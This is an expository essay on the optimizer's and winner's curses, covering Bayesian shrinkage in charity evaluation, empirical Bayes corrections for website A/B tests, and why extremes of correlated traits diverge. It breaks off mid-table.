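Unlike bidders for an oil lease, a company choosing among its own investment projects or a donor choosing among charities compares options that differ in true value, so a high estimate is evidence of both a good option and a lucky error. The chosen option still tends to be worth less than estimated. *The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) named this effect and proposed a correction. Smith and Winkler are decision analysts, who estimate the value of a client's alternatives and recommend the one with the highest estimate. They suspected that the effect helps explain why executives are skeptical of such recommendations.

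Smith and Winkler's *The Optimizer's Curse* cites a short 1974 note by Keith Brown on the apparent bias in revenue estimates for investment projects. It also uses the term "postdecision surprise", from a 1984 paper by Harrison and March, for the amount by which a result exceeds its estimate. When estimates are too high on average, the average surprise is negative by the same amount.

True value here means what the analysts would calculate with unlimited time and money, which a $50,000 study can only estimate. The actual result also depends on luck that no analysis could predict. That luck averages out over many decisions, but the overstatement caused by picking the highest estimate does not.

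### Three projects worth nothing

Smith and Winkler start with three projects whose true value is exactly zero. The estimates are unbiased, and their errors are independent and normally distributed with the same standard deviation. The highest of the three estimates averages 0.85 standard deviations above zero. If the standard deviation is $10 million, a company that picks the project with the highest estimate expects $8.5 million on average and gets nothing. As in the oil auctions, the overstatement grows with the number of estimates.

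The result doesn't depend on the projects being equal or the errors being normal. Ben-Haim (2019), in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse*, gives a proof that needs only one line:

U_chosen − V_chosen ≥ U_chosen − V_best ≥ U_best − V_best

The left-hand inequality holds because the chosen project can't be worth more than the best one, and the right-hand inequality holds because the chosen project has the highest estimate. If the estimates are unbiased, U_best − V_best averages zero, so the overstatement on the left averages zero or more. It averages zero only if the same project would get the highest estimate whatever the errors.

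### When the projects differ

Smith and Winkler then separate the three true values by equal gaps. In the table, all amounts are in standard deviations of error.

| Gap between neighbouring projects | Chance of picking the best | Overstatement | Winning estimate minus best true value | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 33% | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0 |
| 0.4 | 50% | 0.78 | 0.51 | 0.27 |
| 1.0 | 73% | 0.54 | 0.22 | 0.32 |
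| 2.0 | 92% | 0.21 | 0.05 | 0.16 |
| 3.0 | 98% | 0.07 | 0.00 | 0.07 |

The overstatements come from Smith and Winkler (2007), *Correction to: "The Optimizer's Curse"*. The original paper gave much lower values, such as 0.22 instead of 0.54 at a gap of 1.0. Tim Nieman, a consultant, noticed the mistake. The old numbers still circulate, for example in Ben-Haim's notes.

Smith and Winkler attribute their original figures, in the fourth column, to an error in their simulation model. Those figures are within about a hundredth of the middle term in the proof, which is the winning estimate minus the true value of the best project. If the simulation calculated that term, it left out the shortfall, which equals the difference between the two columns by the identity of Berman and colleagues.

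As in the normal model, wider differences reduce the overstatement, while the shortfall first rises and then falls. At a gap of 0.4, the company picks the wrong project half of the time but loses little with each mistake. At a gap of 3.0, it loses a lot when it picks the wrong project, but this happens only about one time in fifty.

### Combining the estimate with a prior

The remedy that Smith and Winkler propose is Bayesian, which means that the chooser starts with a prior distribution of true values and updates it on the evidence. The average of the updated distribution is the posterior mean. If true values and errors are normal and independent, it is

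posterior mean = αU + (1 − α)m, where α = 1/(1 + σ_X²/σ_V²).

The weight α is the reliability r, so this is the shrinkage formula from the normal model, except that each option can now have its own weight and prior mean. If errors have the same standard deviation as true values, α is 0.5. If errors are twice as large, α falls to 0.2, and if they are ten times as large, to 0.01. The weight depends only on this ratio, so a class of projects with twice the error of another gets the same weight if its true values are also twice as spread out.

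*The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It* (Muehlhauser, 2011) introduced the idea to many readers interested in AI and charity. One of them raised the obvious objection that the adjusted figures are still only estimates, so choosing the highest should cause the same disappointment.

*Crossvalidation and the Disappointed Optimizer* (2019) gives a short proof that choosing the option with the highest posterior mean does not lead to disappointment on average. Whenever the chooser sees the same set of estimates, they pick the same option. The average true value of that option across those occasions is, by definition, its posterior mean, so the average surprise is zero. This holds for every set of estimates, so the average surprise is also zero overall.

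Choosing the option with the highest posterior mean also leads to better choices, or at least no worse ones, because that option has the highest average true value for any given set of estimates. No other rule that uses the same information can do better on average.

The formula for α doesn't include the number of options. If the errors are independent and a donor already knows the prior, a low estimate for one charity provides no information about the true value of another, so once the donor has shrunk every estimate correctly, they can compare any number of charities without further correction. An oil company does have to lower its estimate further when it has more rivals, because their estimates all concern the same lease.

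### Thirty charities

Suppose an evaluator estimates how many lives each of 30 charities saves per million dollars. True values average zero with a standard deviation of 100, so some charities do harm, and the estimation errors have a standard deviation of 50. The estimates then have a standard deviation of about 112. If they are normally distributed, the highest of the 30 will be, on average, 2.04 standard deviations above the mean.

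The formulas give an average of 228 lives for the winner's estimated value, 183 for its true value, and 204 for the true value of the best charity. Donors who follow the recommendation therefore do very well, but on average the evaluator overstates the winner's value by 46 lives, or 25%, and the winner's true value is 22 lives below that of the best charity. In ten thousand simulated rounds, the median overstatement was about 50 lives, and the evaluator picked the best charity slightly more than half the time.

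The weight is 1/(1 + 50²/100²) = 0.8, and 0.8 × 228 gives about 183, the winner's average true value. A wrong prior can make the correction too small or too large. If the evaluator believes that true values have a standard deviation of 500, the weight is 0.99, and the estimate falls only to 226. If the evaluator believes it is 50, the weight is 0.5, and the estimate falls to 114, which is much too low. Neither error changes the order of the charities, so it would matter only in comparing them with something outside the list, such as giving cash directly to poor families.

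### Errors that options share

These calculations assume that errors are independent, but estimates often share an input. Smith and Winkler give the example of a company comparing several ways to develop one oil field, whose estimated values all depend on the same estimate of how much oil is there.

Suppose two projects have the same true value, and each estimate is equally likely to be $1 million too high or $1 million too low. If the errors are independent, at least one estimate is too high 75% of the time, so the winning estimate is too high by $500,000 on average. If the errors are always identical, the winning estimate is too high as often as it is too low, so the average overstatement is zero. If the errors are always opposite, one estimate is always too high, so the average overstatement is $1 million.

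An error that raises or lowers every estimate equally doesn't affect which option ranks first, so it doesn't add to the winner's expected overstatement. Suppose that half of the error variance in the charity example comes from an error shared by all 30 charities. The winner's estimate then averages 217 lives and its true value averages 193, so the average overstatement falls from 46 lives to 24. An evaluator who wrongly assumed independent errors would still multiply the estimate by 0.8 and report an average of 173, about 19 lives too low.

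Estimates of charities' value usually share errors only within the same type of charity. The estimates for all programs that distribute bed nets may depend on one figure for how many children die of malaria. If that figure is too high, all these programs rise in the ranking, and the evaluator may choose bed nets over vaccines because of that error. Evaluating more bed-net programs wouldn't reveal it.

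### When some options are poorly measured

The option with the highest estimate may not be the best one when some estimates are much less reliable than others. A commenter on Muehlhauser's post illustrated this with a game in which a player chooses one of ten boxes of gold coins, each labelled with an estimate of its contents. One box has an exact label of 50. The labels on the other nine could be off by as much as 19 coins, and the highest of these is 60. Each of the nine actually holds 45 coins, so a player who picks the box labelled 60 gets five fewer coins than if they had picked the box labelled 50.

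In the charity example, suppose that 15 of the 30 charities are speculative. Their true values have the same distribution as the others', but the errors in their estimates have a standard deviation of 200 instead of 50. The evaluator could take the charity with the highest estimate from either group:

| | 15 well-measured charities | 15 speculative charities |
|---|---|---|
| Standard deviation of errors | 50 | 200 |
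| Highest estimate, on average | 194 | 388 |
| Weight α | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| True value of that charity, on average | 155 | 78 |

The leading speculative charity looks twice as good as the leading well-measured one but is really about half as good. An evaluator who picked the highest of all 30 estimates chose a speculative charity in 93% of simulated rounds and the worse of the two leading charities in about 70%.

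The resulting choice saves just under 90 lives per million dollars on average, compared with 155 if the evaluator had ignored the speculative charities. In the normal model with equally reliable estimates, considering more options never makes the choice worse on average. Here, doubling the list by including the speculative charities reduces the average by about 65 lives per million dollars.

Shrinkage corrects for this. With a prior mean of zero and weights of 0.8 for well-measured charities and 0.2 for speculative ones, a speculative charity needs an estimate four times as high to rank equally. With shrinkage, the evaluator chose a well-measured charity in about 90% of the simulations and picked the better of the two leaders in about 75%. The average true value of the choice was slightly higher than 155, because a speculative charity occasionally had an estimate high enough to be worth choosing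 even after shrinkage.

The simulation gave both groups the same distribution of true values, so speculative charities are no worse on average, and the best of the 30 charities is equally likely to come from either group. But the evaluator has less chance of identifying a good speculative charity. If the speculative charities' true values were four times as spread out as the others', both groups would have a weight of 0.8, and the evaluator would be right to choose the charity with the highest estimate.

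The statistician Andrew Gelman takes a milder view of the curse in *The optimizer's curse* (2026), where he writes that the problem is excessive optimism about what decisions will achieve, not bad decisions. He and two colleagues, Erwann Rogard and Hao Lu, had studied a related problem in 2007 without knowing of Smith and Winkler's work. Their decision-maker makes a separate choice in each of many situations, as a hospital does when it chooses between two treatments for each type of patient, and wants to know how well the whole policy will do.

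If the two treatments are equally good for every type of patient, the hospital loses nothing by choosing the one with the higher estimate. But if the errors are independent and equally large, it overestimates the chosen treatment by 0.56 standard deviations of error on average. Averaging over a hundred types of patient doesn't remove this bias, because all hundred estimates have it.

Gelman's description fits cases where the chooser has made the best use of the available information or where all the options are equally well measured. It doesn't fit an evaluator who ranks well-measured and speculative charities by their raw estimates, because such an evaluator could have saved far more lives with the same information. Gelman notes that Smith and Winkler dealt with options of differing uncertainty, while he and his colleagues dealt with a series of two-way choices.

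### Where the prior comes from

In practice, evaluators don't know how much the true values or the errors vary. They see only the estimates, which combine both. A standard deviation of 112 among the estimates could come from true differences of 100 and errors of 50, which calls for a weight of 0.8 on each estimate, or from true differences of 50 and errors of 100, which calls for 0.2. A company that has run many similar experiments can estimate the prior from their results, but charities rarely have comparable records.

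*Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage* warns that Bayesian estimates are sensitive to the choice of prior, and arguably more so after selection, because selected options tend to have estimates far from the prior mean. In the example with 30 well-measured charities, changing the weight by 0.1 does not change the adjusted estimate of a charity with an estimate of zero, but moves the winner's by 23 lives.

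Muehlhauser called the Bayesian solution "rather straightforward". Christian Smith disagreed in Coverage Critic's *The Optimizer's Curse & Wrong-Way Reductions* (2019). Smith had led the main cost-effectiveness analyses at GiveWell, which recommends charities to donors. He accepts that the method may work very well for an organization with plenty of data on its past estimates and the measured results. But few charitable programs have rigorous measurements of their impact, and many causes donors now consider are too new to have a track record.

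A "wrong-way reduction", a term Smith takes from the writer David Chapman, replaces a hard problem with a simple procedure that requires something nobody has, in this case the prior. Smith argues that ignorance is not, in general, a probability distribution, though treating all possibilities as equally likely is sometimes sensible, as when a friend is waiting one block away and you don't know in which direction. He illustrates this with his own guesses about whether anyone will develop a computer emulation of a human brain in his lifetime. He thinks of 1 in 10,000, then of 1 in 100, and settles on 1 in 1,000 as a compromise. A ranking that multiplies several such numbers may put a cause at the top because of an arbitrary guess.

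GiveWell's co-founder Holden Karnofsky suggested using intuition as the prior because it draws on far more information than anyone could write down. He also thought evaluators could rarely calculate the adjustment explicitly. Smith finds this combination odd, since anyone who can describe a prior distribution can do the calculation, however poorly justified the prior is. Without that description, an evaluator is using ordinary judgment, which Smith thinks is fine as long as nobody mistakes it for a mathematical method.

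The best answer to Smith's charge is that avoiding an explicit prior doesn't avoid the problem of how much weight to give each estimate. Ranking charities by their raw estimates gives each a weight of 1, which would be correct only if the estimates had no error or the true values were spread out without limit. In the example with speculative charities, that assumption is worse than many rough guesses at the spread would be. With average leading estimates of 194 for the well-measured charities and 388 for the speculative ones, the well-measured leader still comes out ahead after adjustment as long as the evaluator believes the standard deviation of true values is below about 187. The real figure is 100, so the evaluator could overestimate it by 80% and still choose correctly, even though the adjusted estimates would be far too high.

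This answer is weaker for causes like brain emulation, where plausible estimates of the spread of true values may differ by several orders of magnitude and the ranking may change many times within that range. For these causes, Smith suggests favouring options that look good under several different models, consulting experts, and funding programs whose results donors can observe soon enough to learn from, and he still doesn't recommend trusting the raw estimates.

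Smith gives the example of bed nets. Randomized trials found that they reduce deaths, malaria tends to decline where people receive them, and separate evidence shows that the insecticide on them kills mosquitoes. In the formula, combining several sources of evidence with independent errors reduces the overall error, so the estimate deserves more weight. Smith's advice and the Bayesian correction therefore often favour the same charities, though his advice gives no number for how much to favour them.

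### GiveWell's adjustments

GiveWell first replied to Smith that it had already looked for a way to adjust its models for the optimizer's curse and hadn't found a promising one. It preferred to question its research more deeply. It had asked an adviser to independently reassess the evidence behind its recommendation of deworming (treating children for parasitic worms) and had funded studies that might prove the recommendation wrong.

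In 2022 GiveWell ran a contest for criticism of its work, and Noah Haber shared first prize for an essay on uncertainty. He proposed that it describe each input to its models with a probability distribution, run simulations to find the resulting distribution of cost-effectiveness, and base decisions on a low value such as the 20th percentile. Another entry, *Why GiveWell should use complete uncertainty quantification*, argued for measuring the uncertainty of every input and then possibly applying an explicit Bayesian correction to the final estimates.

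GiveWell's *How We Plan to Approach Uncertainty in Our Cost-Effectiveness Models*, published in December 2023, rejected Haber's decision rule. GiveWell's models combine the size of a health problem, a program's effect on it and the cost of reaching each person. Its researchers already adjust these inputs when the raw data seem implausible to them, so penalizing the final estimate for uncertainty as well would count the same doubt twice. They also find it easier to judge whether an effect on income is plausible than whether a cost-effectiveness figure is.

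The largest adjustments are to the effects that trials have measured:

| Program | Share of the measured effect that GiveWell keeps | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Malaria medicine for children in the rainy season | About 100% | Several well-conducted trials with fairly consistent results |
| Vitamin A supplements | 74% | Possibly weaker trials, and less understanding of how the supplements prevent deaths |
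| Deworming | 13% | One trial, and a surprisingly large effect on adult income |

The deworming trial found that treated children earned about 10% more as adults. GiveWell's models count 13% of that effect, an increase of about 1.3%. GiveWell doesn't derive shares such as 13% or 74% from a formal prior. If they were Bayesian weights with a prior mean of zero, 13% would imply errors about 2.6 times as large as the spread of true effects, and 74% about 0.6 times as large.

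Adjusting the inputs can be enough in principle. Suppose each adjusted input is a correct posterior mean, the remaining errors in the inputs are independent, and cost is entered as people reached per dollar, so that the final estimate is the product of the inputs. The average of a product of independent quantities is the product of their averages, so the final estimate is also a correct posterior mean. The program with the highest estimate will then be, on average, as good as estimated.

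Haber's rule can penalize uncertain charities too little or too much. In the example with speculative charities, a simulation using the raw estimates would give the leading speculative charity a 20th percentile of about 220 lives and the leading well-measured one about 152, so the evaluator would still choose the speculative charity. If the evaluator shrinks the estimates first, choosing the charity with the highest shrunken estimate already saves the most lives on average, so using the 20th percentile penalizes uncertain charities too heavily.

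GiveWell's approach depends on its researchers noticing every input that needs adjusting, and it found cases where they hadn't. Bed nets work less well where mosquitoes resist the insecticide. Tests for resistance expose mosquitoes to the insecticide and count how many die, and in many countries the share that die ranges from 0% to 100% across tests. GiveWell had used each country's average without shrinking it, and so reduced the estimated benefit of nets by 59% in Chad but only 14% in neighbouring Nigeria. It concluded that much of this difference was probably noise and that it might have been directing too little money to Chad.

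GiveWell found a similar problem with the vaccine against rotavirus, which causes diarrhoea. Its figures implied that rotavirus caused 36% of young children's deaths from diarrhoea in the Nigerian state of Bauchi but only 2% in the Indian state of Bihar, which would make the vaccine nearly useless against such deaths in Bihar. Yet in an Indian trial the vaccine reduced severe gastroenteritis by 54%. GiveWell noted that dividing data by age, region and disease makes it especially easy to select on noise. The remedy for both problems is to pull each local figure toward a regional average or another plausible value.

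GiveWell also agreed to publish ranges for its main inputs and, in some cases, for its final estimates. A simplified model of bed nets in Uganda gave a best guess of 18 times the value of giving people cash, with a 25th percentile of 7 and a 75th percentile of 27. GiveWell later acknowledged that it was behind schedule in adding ranges for its final estimates and repeated that it didn't intend to base decisions on those ranges.

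Neither side can show that its method gives better answers, because nobody observes the true effects. GiveWell acknowledges this about deworming, where it counts 13% of the measured effect. If the right share were 5%, its estimate of the gain in income would be more than twice as high as it should be, and if the right share were 30%, the estimate would be less than half of what it should be. GiveWell thinks follow-up data may settle some of these questions, but it doesn't expect to learn the right values for most of the inputs to its models.

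## Choosing the winning version in website experiments

Unlike most charities, large internet companies have records good enough to supply a prior, because they run thousands of randomized experiments and can repeat any of them. In these experiments, called A/B tests, a company shows its current page to one random group of users and a changed version to another, then compares an outcome such as revenue per user. U is the measured gain, V is the gain the company would get by giving everyone the change, and X is the error due to which users happened to land in which group. Random assignment makes X average zero, and with many users its distribution is close to normal. The company can calculate the standard deviation of X, called the standard error, from how much the outcome varies among users.

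Companies commonly launch a change if its measured gain is statistically significant, which usually means that it exceeds zero by about two standard errors.

### Why the launched gains don't add up

Suppose a company tests 1,000 changes. Their true gains are normally distributed around zero with a standard deviation of 0.1% of revenue, and each test has a standard error of 0.1%. About 83 changes pass the usual threshold of 1.96 standard errors. Their measured gains average 0.26% and add up to 21.6%, but the reliability is 0.5, so their true gains add up to only 10.8%. The measured total is too high because the company counts only the tests that passed, whereas the total for all 1,000 changes would be right on average.

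For a change with true gain v, the average contribution to this excess is σ_X φ((c − v)/σ_X), where c is the launch threshold and φ is the height of the standard normal curve. The contribution is largest when the true gain equals the threshold, because the company will launch a much better change whatever the error and will almost never launch a much worse one.

Lee and Shen (2018), in *Winner's Curse*, studied the combined gain of many launches. *MUSE* (2025), a paper on designing tests with several versions, describes their estimators as adjusting for the upward bias that comes from adding up only significant results. *Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage*, by researchers at Meta, says that Lee and Shen use plug-in estimators, which substitute measured quantities for unknown true ones, and resample the data to get confidence intervals. Their method corrects the total,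 while the Meta researchers wanted to correct the estimated gain of each launch.

Kessler (2024), in *Overcoming the winner's curse*, points out that the excess can also distort how a company divides resources between teams, because it is smaller when tests have more statistical power. Suppose a second team has equally good ideas but four times as many users per test, which halves its standard error. The measured effect of its launches averages 0.16%, compared with 0.26% for the first team. The true average is about 0.13% for both, so a manager who compared the measured averages would reward the first team for its noisier tests.

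A company can measure the combined gain directly by keeping a random group of users on the old version throughout the year and then comparing them with everyone else. The software company Datadog describes this method, called a holdout. Users in the holdout go without the improvements in the meantime, and the comparison doesn't show how much each launch contributed.

### Learning the prior from past tests

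The evaluator of thirty charities saw estimates with a standard deviation of 112 and couldn't tell how much of that was error. People who run website experiments know the standard error of their estimates, so they can subtract the variance due to error. If past estimates have a standard deviation of 0.15% and the standard error is 0.1%, the variance of the true gains is 0.15² − 0.1² = 0.0125, which is a standard deviation of about 0.11%. Each estimate then gets a weight of 0.0125/0.0225, or 0.56. The calculation has to include failed tests, because the winners alone would suggest that most changes work.

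Statisticians call this approach empirical Bayes. Azevedo, Deng and colleagues (2019), in *Empirical Bayes Estimation of Treatment Effects with Many A/B Tests*, review several ways to do it. The subtraction above is enough if true gains follow a bell curve. If they don't, a company can use Tweedie's formula, which needs no assumption about their shape:

E[V | U = u] = u + σ_X² × (slope of log f at u)

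Here f(u) is the density of measured values, meaning how common results near u are among all the tests. The formula goes back to a 1956 paper by Herbert Robbins. *Tweedie's Formula and Selection Bias* (Efron, 2011) examines it as a correction for the largest of many estimates.

The proof is short when errors are normal and all tests have the same standard error. For a true value v, the density of the measurement is a bell curve around v, and its slope at u is (v − u)/σ_X² times its height. Averaging over all the true values gives

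f′(u) = f(u) × (E[V | U = u] − u)/σ_X².

Dividing by f(u) turns the left side into the slope of log f, and rearranging gives the formula. When f is a bell curve, that slope is −(u − m)/σ_U², and the formula reduces to m + r(u − m).

Suppose the standard error is 0.1%, and 60 past tests measured about 0.2% while 30 measured about 0.3%. The count halves over a distance of 0.1, so its natural logarithm falls by 0.69, which gives a slope of −6.9. Multiplying the slope by the square of the standard error, 0.01, gives a correction of −0.07. A test that measures 0.25% therefore has an expected true gain of 0.18%. The more steeply the counts fall, the more likely it is that a test had a smaller true gain and noise raised its measurement.

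Among larger measured effects, the counts may fall more slowly. If six tests measured about 0.8% and five measured about 0.9%, the correction at 0.85% is only −0.02. But with so few tests, the counts could easily have been eight and three, which would make the correction −0.10. The correction is therefore least reliable for the largest measured effects, which are the ones companies most want to correct. Azevedo and colleagues describe one remedy, Lindsey's method, which fits a smooth curve to the logarithm of the density instead of comparing neighbouring counts.

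*Review and further developments in statistical corrections for Winner's Curse* explains that geneticists use the formula the same way when they estimate the effects of many genetic variants at once.

### Rare large successes at Bing

The true effects of changes to Microsoft's search engine Bing are heavy-tailed. Most changes do almost nothing, but a few have effects far larger than expected under a bell curve, and these account for a large share of the total gain. Azevedo and colleagues cite evidence of similar patterns at Facebook and eBay.

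They illustrate the consequences with a prior close to their estimates for Bing. About half of all changes move the main metric by less than 0.003%, while a typical test with 20 million users has a standard error of 0.0224%. They then calculate how large a measured gain must be to justify the cost of launching the change. At that threshold the expected true gain equals the cost, so each threshold also shows how much to shrink a measured gain of that size. The last column below applies the ordinary shrinkage formula with the mean and variance of the Bing data.

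| Measured gain | In standard errors | Expected true gain, heavy-tailed prior | Expected true gain, normal prior |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.011% | 0.47 | 0 | 0.003% |
| 0.054% | 2.39 | 0.010% | 0.021% |
| 0.081% | 3.61 | 0.050% | 0.031% |

A result of 2.39 standard errors is significant by the usual rule, but under the heavy-tailed prior the expected true gain is less than a fifth of the measured gain. At 3.61 standard errors, it is more than three fifths. The expected true gain rises faster than the measured gain between these two results because the higher measurement makes it much more likely that the change is one of the rare large successes. A company that assumed a bell-curve prior would expect too much from the result at 2.39 standard errors and too little from the one at 3.61.

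The usual significance rule also works badly as a launch rule. If launching costs nothing, the company should launch any change whose measured gain exceeds 0.47 standard errors, since even a doubtful change is worth slightly more than zero on average. If launching costs the equivalent of a 0.01% gain, the threshold rises to 2.39. Multiplying that cost by five raises the threshold only to 3.61.

All of this relies on the errors having thin tails, which random assignment and large samples make reasonable.

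Heavy tails also affect how a company should design its tests. In *A/B Testing with Fat Tails*, the same researchers and Justin Rao conclude that a few large tests are best if the tails are not too heavy, but many smaller tests are better if the tails are very heavy. This conclusion comes from the paper's abstract, as quoted in *The inequality of A/B testing*.

A company with 20 million users available for testing could run one test on all of them or a hundred smaller tests, each with a standard error of 0.224%. Suppose the true gains from changes follow a bell curve with a mean of −0.02% and a standard deviation of 0.02%, so most changes do slight harm. In a small test, a change would need a measured gain of about 2.5% before its expected true gain rose above zero. That is about eleven standard deviations above the average result, so the company would never launch anything. In the large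 test, a measured gain of 0.025% is enough, and about one change in fifteen reaches it.

Suppose instead that one change in a hundred raises revenue by 2% and the others do slight harm. A 2% gain is about nine standard errors in a small test, so the company would almost certainly detect it. A hundred small tests have a 63% chance of including at least one such change, compared with 1% for the single large test.

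### Repeated tests at Meta

The Meta researchers designed their hybrid method to shrink ordinary results strongly and leave outstanding ones nearly alone. The prior mean is zero, and the weight on a measurement u is

v/(v + σ_X²), where v = (u² + σ_V²)/4.

Ordinary shrinkage uses σ_V² in place of v, so every test with the same standard error gets the same weight. If σ_V and σ_X are both 0.1%, that weight is 0.5. The hybrid weight rises with the measured gain, from 0.33 at 0.1% to 0.87 at 0.5% and 0.96 at 1%.

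They tried it on 167 experiments that Meta had run a second time on new users. For each method, they compared the estimate from the first run with the result of the second:

| Estimate from the first run | Average absolute difference from the second run, × 1,000 |
|---|---|
| Raw | 1.280 |
| Ordinary shrinkage | 1.121 |
| Hybrid shrinkage | 1.012 |

Ordinary shrinkage reduced the difference by 12%, and the hybrid method reduced it by 21%. The second run has errors of its own, so even the true effects would not have matched it exactly, and the estimates probably improved by more than these percentages suggest. But an absolute difference doesn't show whether an estimate was too high or too low, so this is evidence of better accuracy and only indirectly of less overstatement. In the 2025 version of the paper, the raw 90% intervals covered the result 92% of the time and the others 91%, so shrinkage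 did not visibly improve coverage.

In simulations where the true effects had very heavy tails, ordinary shrinkage did worse than the raw estimates because it shrank the few large successes far too much. It also reduced the estimated revenue gain too much when a company launched only versions that showed gains in both clicks and revenue, but estimated the revenue gain from revenue data alone. If the two effects are correlated, passing the test for clicks is additional evidence that the revenue gain is real.

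A correct prior accounts for selection when a company tests many different changes and estimates the effects of those that passed. If the company instead tests one change forty times and reports only the runs that passed, it needs a further correction, because every run measures the same true effect and the failed runs are also evidence about it.

### Which error to correct

Researchers who study website experiments use the term "winner's curse" for different quantities. Berman and colleagues distinguish the selective winner's curse, which is the winner's measured value minus its own true value, from the global winner's curse, which is the winner's measured value minus the true value of the best version. Suppose version A truly raises revenue by 2.0% and version B by 1.5%, but B wins the test with a measured increase of 2.0%. The global curse is zero because B's measured increase equals A's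 true increase. The company still gets half a percentage point less than it expects from B, and half a point less than A would have delivered.

In simulations comparing corrections, none was best for every purpose. Cross-fitting picks a winner on one part of the data, measures it on another, and then swaps the parts. It gave the least biased estimate of the winner's own value when the versions were equal or moderately different. A bootstrap correction, which uses resampled data to estimate the bias, did better at estimating the value of the truly best version when the differences were moderate. When the versions differed greatly, the uncorrected estimate was best for both values.

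Berman and colleagues recommend choosing a version by its raw average whenever the versions differ at all, because the raw averages use all the data. If researchers must adopt one of several equally well-measured interventions, shrinkage changes only the forecast of how well it will perform, not which one they choose.

The winner's curse can change the decision when the winning version also has to be worth its cost. In the Bing example, if launching a change has a cost equivalent to a 0.02% gain, a change that measures 0.054% looks worth launching, but its expected true gain is only 0.010%, which is less than the cost.

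But an unbiased estimate isn't always better for this decision. Berman and colleagues consider a company that already has a well-tested page and will replace it only if confident that the new one is better. Many corrections reduce bias but increase variance, and with wider intervals, the company may reject a page that really is better.

### Testing the winner again

Running the winning test again on new users gives an unbiased result, as long as the company reports that result whatever it is. The Meta researchers consider it impractical to repeat tests on a large scale, because this takes up users who could be testing something new.

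Shrinking the result of the first test can be more accurate than repeating the test. If true gains and measurement errors both have a standard deviation of 0.1%, the shrunken result has a typical error of 0.07%, while a second test of the same size has a typical error of 0.1%. Combining the prior with both tests reduces the error to 0.06%. But the 0.07% figure assumes that the prior is correct, while the error of a repeat doesn't depend on the prior. Repeating a sample of tests can therefore also check the prior. If the correct weight is 0.5, the second results should be about half as far above the mean as the first ones were.

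Companies can make a similar check without new users by splitting each old test at random into two smaller ones and predicting the result of one half from the other. Azevedo and colleagues attribute this method to Coey and Cunningham. The halves are noisier than the full test, so the slope is lower (one third instead of one half in this example), and the company has to convert it to the slope for a full test. *Evaluating Decision Rules Across Many Weak Experiments* (2025) uses splitting to choose a launch rule. A rule may look good on past tests partly because of errors in those tests, and adding more tests doesn't remove this bias if each test stays small. Splitting every test made the bias many times smaller.

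*Inference on Winners* (Andrews, Kitagawa and McCloskey, 2024) takes another approach, which uses neither a prior nor new data. It finds which true values would make the winner's result typical, given that it won, and produces an estimate that is equally likely to be too high or too low. With independent errors, this estimate depends on how close the runner-up was. Suppose the winner measured 0.30% with a standard error of 0.1%. If the runner-up measured 0.10%, winning required little luck, and the estimate is just under 0.30%. If the runner-up measured 0.28%, the estimate falls to about −0.03%.

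Such a large correction for a near tie comes with a very wide confidence interval, so they also propose a hybrid procedure that limits the width. Berman and colleagues found it more stable than resampling methods, but its intervals were wider than necessary. Shrinkage, by contrast, would give the winner the same estimate whatever the runner-up's result. A company with thousands of comparable tests has good reason to use the prior they supply, but a government that has run one large trial has no such prior.

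Fresh data reliably corrects the winner's curse when everyone gets the same version. It can fail when a company uses one statistical model to choose which version each user gets and a second to predict how well those choices will work. Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin (2026), in *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions*, show that separate data for the second model may not help. Both models may overestimate the same option for the same kind of person, for example because both pull their predictions toward zero where data is scarce. Options that the first model overestimates are more likely to be chosen, and the second model then repeats the error.

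One simulation of matching refugees to cities was built so that no matching could raise employment above what random placement achieves. The standard method still reported a gain of about 60%, within the 22% to 75% range that published studies had estimated for real refugees. Of 55 papers in the journal *Management Science* that reported gains from data-driven decisions, 53 relied on model-based evaluation.

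Alternatively, researchers can randomly assign people to options and evaluate the matching method only on those who received the option it would have chosen. This doesn't require predicting how anyone would have fared under a different option, but it uses only part of the data and can be very imprecise when there are many options. After Bastani and colleagues shared their criticism, one of the refugee-matching teams produced estimates of this kind and found gains.

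## Tall people and basketball players

Height and basketball ability have no common unit, so it is impossible to calculate how much a person's height overstates their ability. A website experiment allows that calculation because the measured gain and the true gain are both amounts of revenue. A scout who expects the tallest person in a crowd to be the best player can still be wrong, but only about that person's rank.

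*Why the tails come apart* (Gregory Lewis, 2014) tries to explain why that expectation usually fails. The average player in the NBA, the top professional league, is about 6 feet 7 inches tall. Roughly one American man in 2,000 is taller than that. That is tens of thousands of men, but the league has room for only about 450 players. In tennis, the players with the fastest serves on record were very good but not the best of their time.

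### The crowd just below the top

Suppose someone plots a large population with height on the horizontal axis and ability on the vertical one, both in standard deviations from the average. If the two traits are correlated, the points form a tilted ellipse. Because its ends are rounded, the tallest person (the point furthest to the right) is not the best player (the highest point). If the ellipse reaches 4 standard deviations in each direction, the tallest person is 4ρ standard deviations above average in ability, and the best player is 4ρ above average in height. When ρ is 0.5, both are 2 standard deviations above average. Lewis gives this example for an R-square of 0.5, but R-square is ρ squared, so the figure would be 2.8.

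He also explains the pattern by counting people. In his example, wealth depends on only two traits, intelligence and conscientiousness, which matter equally and vary independently. If ten people are 4 standard deviations above average in intelligence, about 500 are 3 above, by his rough count. The most conscientious of the ten will be about 1.5 standard deviations above average, for a total of 5.5. The most conscientious of the 500 will be about 3 above average, for a total of 6. The richest person therefore probably comes from the larger, slightly less intelligent group, even though the smaller group is richer on average.

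Lewis considers another explanation, that too much of a useful trait does harm, as when very tall players lose agility. He thinks such trade-offs are common, but it would be odd if a hidden one explained every case, including why the fastest runners aren't the best footballers and why the tallest people aren't the heaviest. His model includes no trade-offs, and the highest scorers on one measure still tend not to be the highest on the other.

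A commenter on the essay added that selecting people by their outcome can make a useful predictor look useless. In Lewis's model, if two people are equally wealthy, the more intelligent one must be less conscientious. Likewise, a short man reaches the NBA only if he is exceptionally skilled, so someone who studied only NBA players might find that height hardly mattered, even though it could still be a good guide to who can play basketball among ordinary people.

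### Extreme on both traits

Two facts about normally distributed traits are easy to confuse. The first is that, for any correlation ρ below 1, the chance that someone in the top fraction p for height is also in the top fraction p for ability approaches zero as p shrinks. Statisticians call this asymptotic independence. De Carvalho and Ramos (2012), in *Bivariate Extreme Statistics, II*, credit the result to Sibuya's 1960 paper *Bivariate extreme statistics, I*. The second is that average ability keeps rising with height, without limit.

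In this table, average ability is in standard deviations above the population mean:

| Group selected for height | Chance of being in the same top fraction for ability, ρ = 0.5 | Same, ρ = 0.9 | Average ability, ρ = 0.5 | Same, ρ = 0.9 |
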